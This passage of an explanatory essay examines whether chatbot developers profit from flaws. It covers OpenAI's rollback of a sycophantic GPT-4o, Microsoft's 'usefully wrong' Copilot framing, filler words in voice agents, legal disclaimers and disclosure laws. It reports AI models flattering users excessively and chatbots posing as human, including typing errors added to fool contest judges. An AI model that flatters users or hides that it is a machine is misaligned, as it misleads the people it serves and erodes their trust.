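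OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thinks this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later said this was "the wrong call".

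Press reports put more weight on how often users came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, they found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, and that the new version won its test because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention return rates, but it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

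This is the strongest evidence that a developer's commercial measures can favour behaviour that is bad for users, because it covers what people did as well as what they said they would do. It also means the argument no longer has to assume that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model. A company that keeps whichever version people return to most will keep a likeable flaw in the same way, even if nobody planned or even noticed it.

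However, the flaw that did best in this test was excessive agreement, and users who enjoyed it probably didn't see it as a flaw. Neither account gives evidence that people came back because ChatGPT hesitated or made mistakes.

The withdrawal also shows that such gains can be short-lived. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later said it would treat reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. These are promises, and the incentive to please people remains. The University of Oxford researchers who found that warmth training made models less accurate wrote a year later that companies were still under pressure to build engaging AI.

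### "Usefully wrong"

In March 2023, Microsoft announced Copilot, its AI assistant for programs such as Word and Excel. Microsoft's presenters said Copilot would sometimes be right and sometimes "usefully wrong", according to a CNBC report quoted by Super Punch (2023). The idea was that people who knew Copilot could get facts wrong would correct its draft and still finish sooner than if they had started from nothing.

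In a later article on the phrase, Microsoft compares Copilot to a colleague in a brainstorming session. Someone who asks for 20 titles for a presentation doesn't need all of them to be good, because one or two may lead to a better idea. Microsoft also tells readers that it is crucial to check that AI-generated content is complete and correct. It was still using the phrase in a training course, *Examine the art and science of working with AI*.

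The comparison works for titles, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and is obvious to anyone. A wrong sales figure in the same presentation is useless and looks just like a correct one. The phrase "usefully wrong" covers both cases, so it can make people more relaxed about errors in general without helping them find the harmful ones. It resembles a standing disclaimer in this way, but it makes the product look better.

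The phrase is the closest a large company has come to presenting its product's mistakes as part of the appeal. But Microsoft was describing errors it could not yet prevent, and there is no sign that it wanted more of them. Its adverts promote Copilot as accurate, showing it correctly answering questions about whatever is on the screen. Antonio G. Di Benedetto of The Verge spent a week asking it the same questions and found that it repeatedly got things wrong, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Testing Microsoft's Copilot Ads*.

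Other developers also promote their products as competent. OpenAI promoted its GPT-6 models partly on their factuality, and developers compete on test scores. Even LiveKit, in its guide to adding "um"s, recommends one way of building voice agents partly because it makes them more reliable at using other software.

There is little reason to expect admissions of doubt to benefit developers in the short term. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges led people to better answers but made them less willing to use the system again, which would have hurt its developer. Such admissions might still help developers over a longer period, since people judge confident errors more harshly once they discover them, but a developer that runs A/B tests for a few weeks would mostly see users' reluctance to return.

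### Would a developer plant mistakes?

Neither these companies' own documents nor press reports about them show a firm planting wrong answers to make people like its product. In one similar case, mentioned by Bluvstein and colleagues, programmers added typing errors to their chatbots to make them seem human in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. But those programmers were trying to fool judges, not keep customers, and a typing error is only a surface quirk.

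The other case is a sample prompt in LiveKit's guide that tells a customer support agent, "You make the same kinds of mistakes that normal people make." Taken literally, this could lead the agent to give a customer the wrong refund or delivery date, but LiveKit presents the prompt as an example of instructions too vague to work. The detailed version it recommends adds only pauses, laughter and loose grammar.

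Planting errors would also be bad business. In the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people offered less for an AI tool the more often they had seen it fail, so planted errors would have to add a lot of appeal to make up for the lower offers.

Developers spend heavily on removing errors from their chatbots, and compete over who has removed the most. If wrong answers made people fond of a chatbot, developers could save a great deal of money by leaving in the many errors their chatbots already make.

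### Other reasons for visible flaws

A user who hears a chatbot hesitate or reads a warning under its answer can't tell whether the developer intended it, or why. But different motives should produce flaws in different places.

| Reason for the flaw | Where it should appear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To seem human or likeable | In harmless places, whatever the difficulty of the question | Pauses in NotebookLM's podcasts |
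| To cover a delay | When the system is slow to reply | Filler words while a voice agent waits |
| To avoid blame | On every answer, or on subjects such as medicine and law | Standing disclaimers |
| To be honest | On the answers the model is least sure of | Well-placed hedges |
| Because the developer can't prevent it | On tasks the model finds hard, and less often as models improve | Invented references |

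Many "um"s in voice products seem intended to cover delays. Agora's developer guide *Talking while waiting* describes a feature that plays a filler word when the main model takes too long, at most once per reply. Fillers are useful even to callers who don't find them charming, because silence on a phone line can make a caller think the connection has failed.

Disclaimers may help a developer in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A court in the U.S. state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A developer that wants this protection has a reason to show a warning on every answer, but no reason to make the warning endearing. A warning on every answer is also the kind that least helps users decide which answers to doubt.

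Some hedges are plausibly motivated by honesty, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models, in published rules, to express uncertainty. Most wrong answers, and some flattery, occur because developers can't prevent them. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw flattery as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, because removing it fully would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A developer whose models still flatter users a year later may be profiting from the flattery, unable to fix it, or both.

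### Which products have most to gain?

The incentive to seem likeably imperfect is strongest for companion apps, because people are paying for the relationship. A stumble or a self-correction can be part of the product. Sen and Lee, whose sociable chatbot kept more credibility when it corrected itself, advise designers to build rapport before delivering corrections. That is good advice if the corrections are true, but a developer could use the same method to make people forgive errors it should have fixed.

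People use a search tool to find something out, and they can easily switch to another one. Charm matters less here, and a visible error makes users doubt the tool's ability to do its main job. Fortune (2023) reported in February that technology leaders, including the head of Google's search business, were warning about chatbots' errors. ChatGPT had still passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. This suggests that people will adopt a product that makes mistakes if it is useful enough, but it isn't evidence that the mistakes attracted them.

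A company that pays for an AI agent to handle customer service calls wants callers to stay on the line and get their problems solved, so it may welcome an "um" if that stops people from hanging up. But it has good reason to fear wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, even though another page on the site had the right information.

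**Coding agents** write and run software, so many of their mistakes show up quickly when a program crashes or fails a test. False confidence hurts an adviser most when people can see the outcome, so a coding agent should gain more than the other three products from saying which parts of its work it is unsure about, and less from seeming endearing.

### Rules on disclosure and manipulation

In the first recording of Duplex that Google played in public, the receptionist did not know she was talking to a machine. Critics objected to this more than to anything else about the system, according to Scientific American, and Google soon said that Duplex would identify itself.

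Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must remind users they know to be children at least every three hours.

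None of these rules bans an "um" or a typing slip from a chatbot that discloses it is an AI, and a few hesitations are unlikely to cause the significant harm that the European ban requires. But the rules do limit the most valuable version of the strategy, which is letting users believe that a person is replying. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return when they believed that a person had written the replies. A developer that has to correct that belief loses this advantage.
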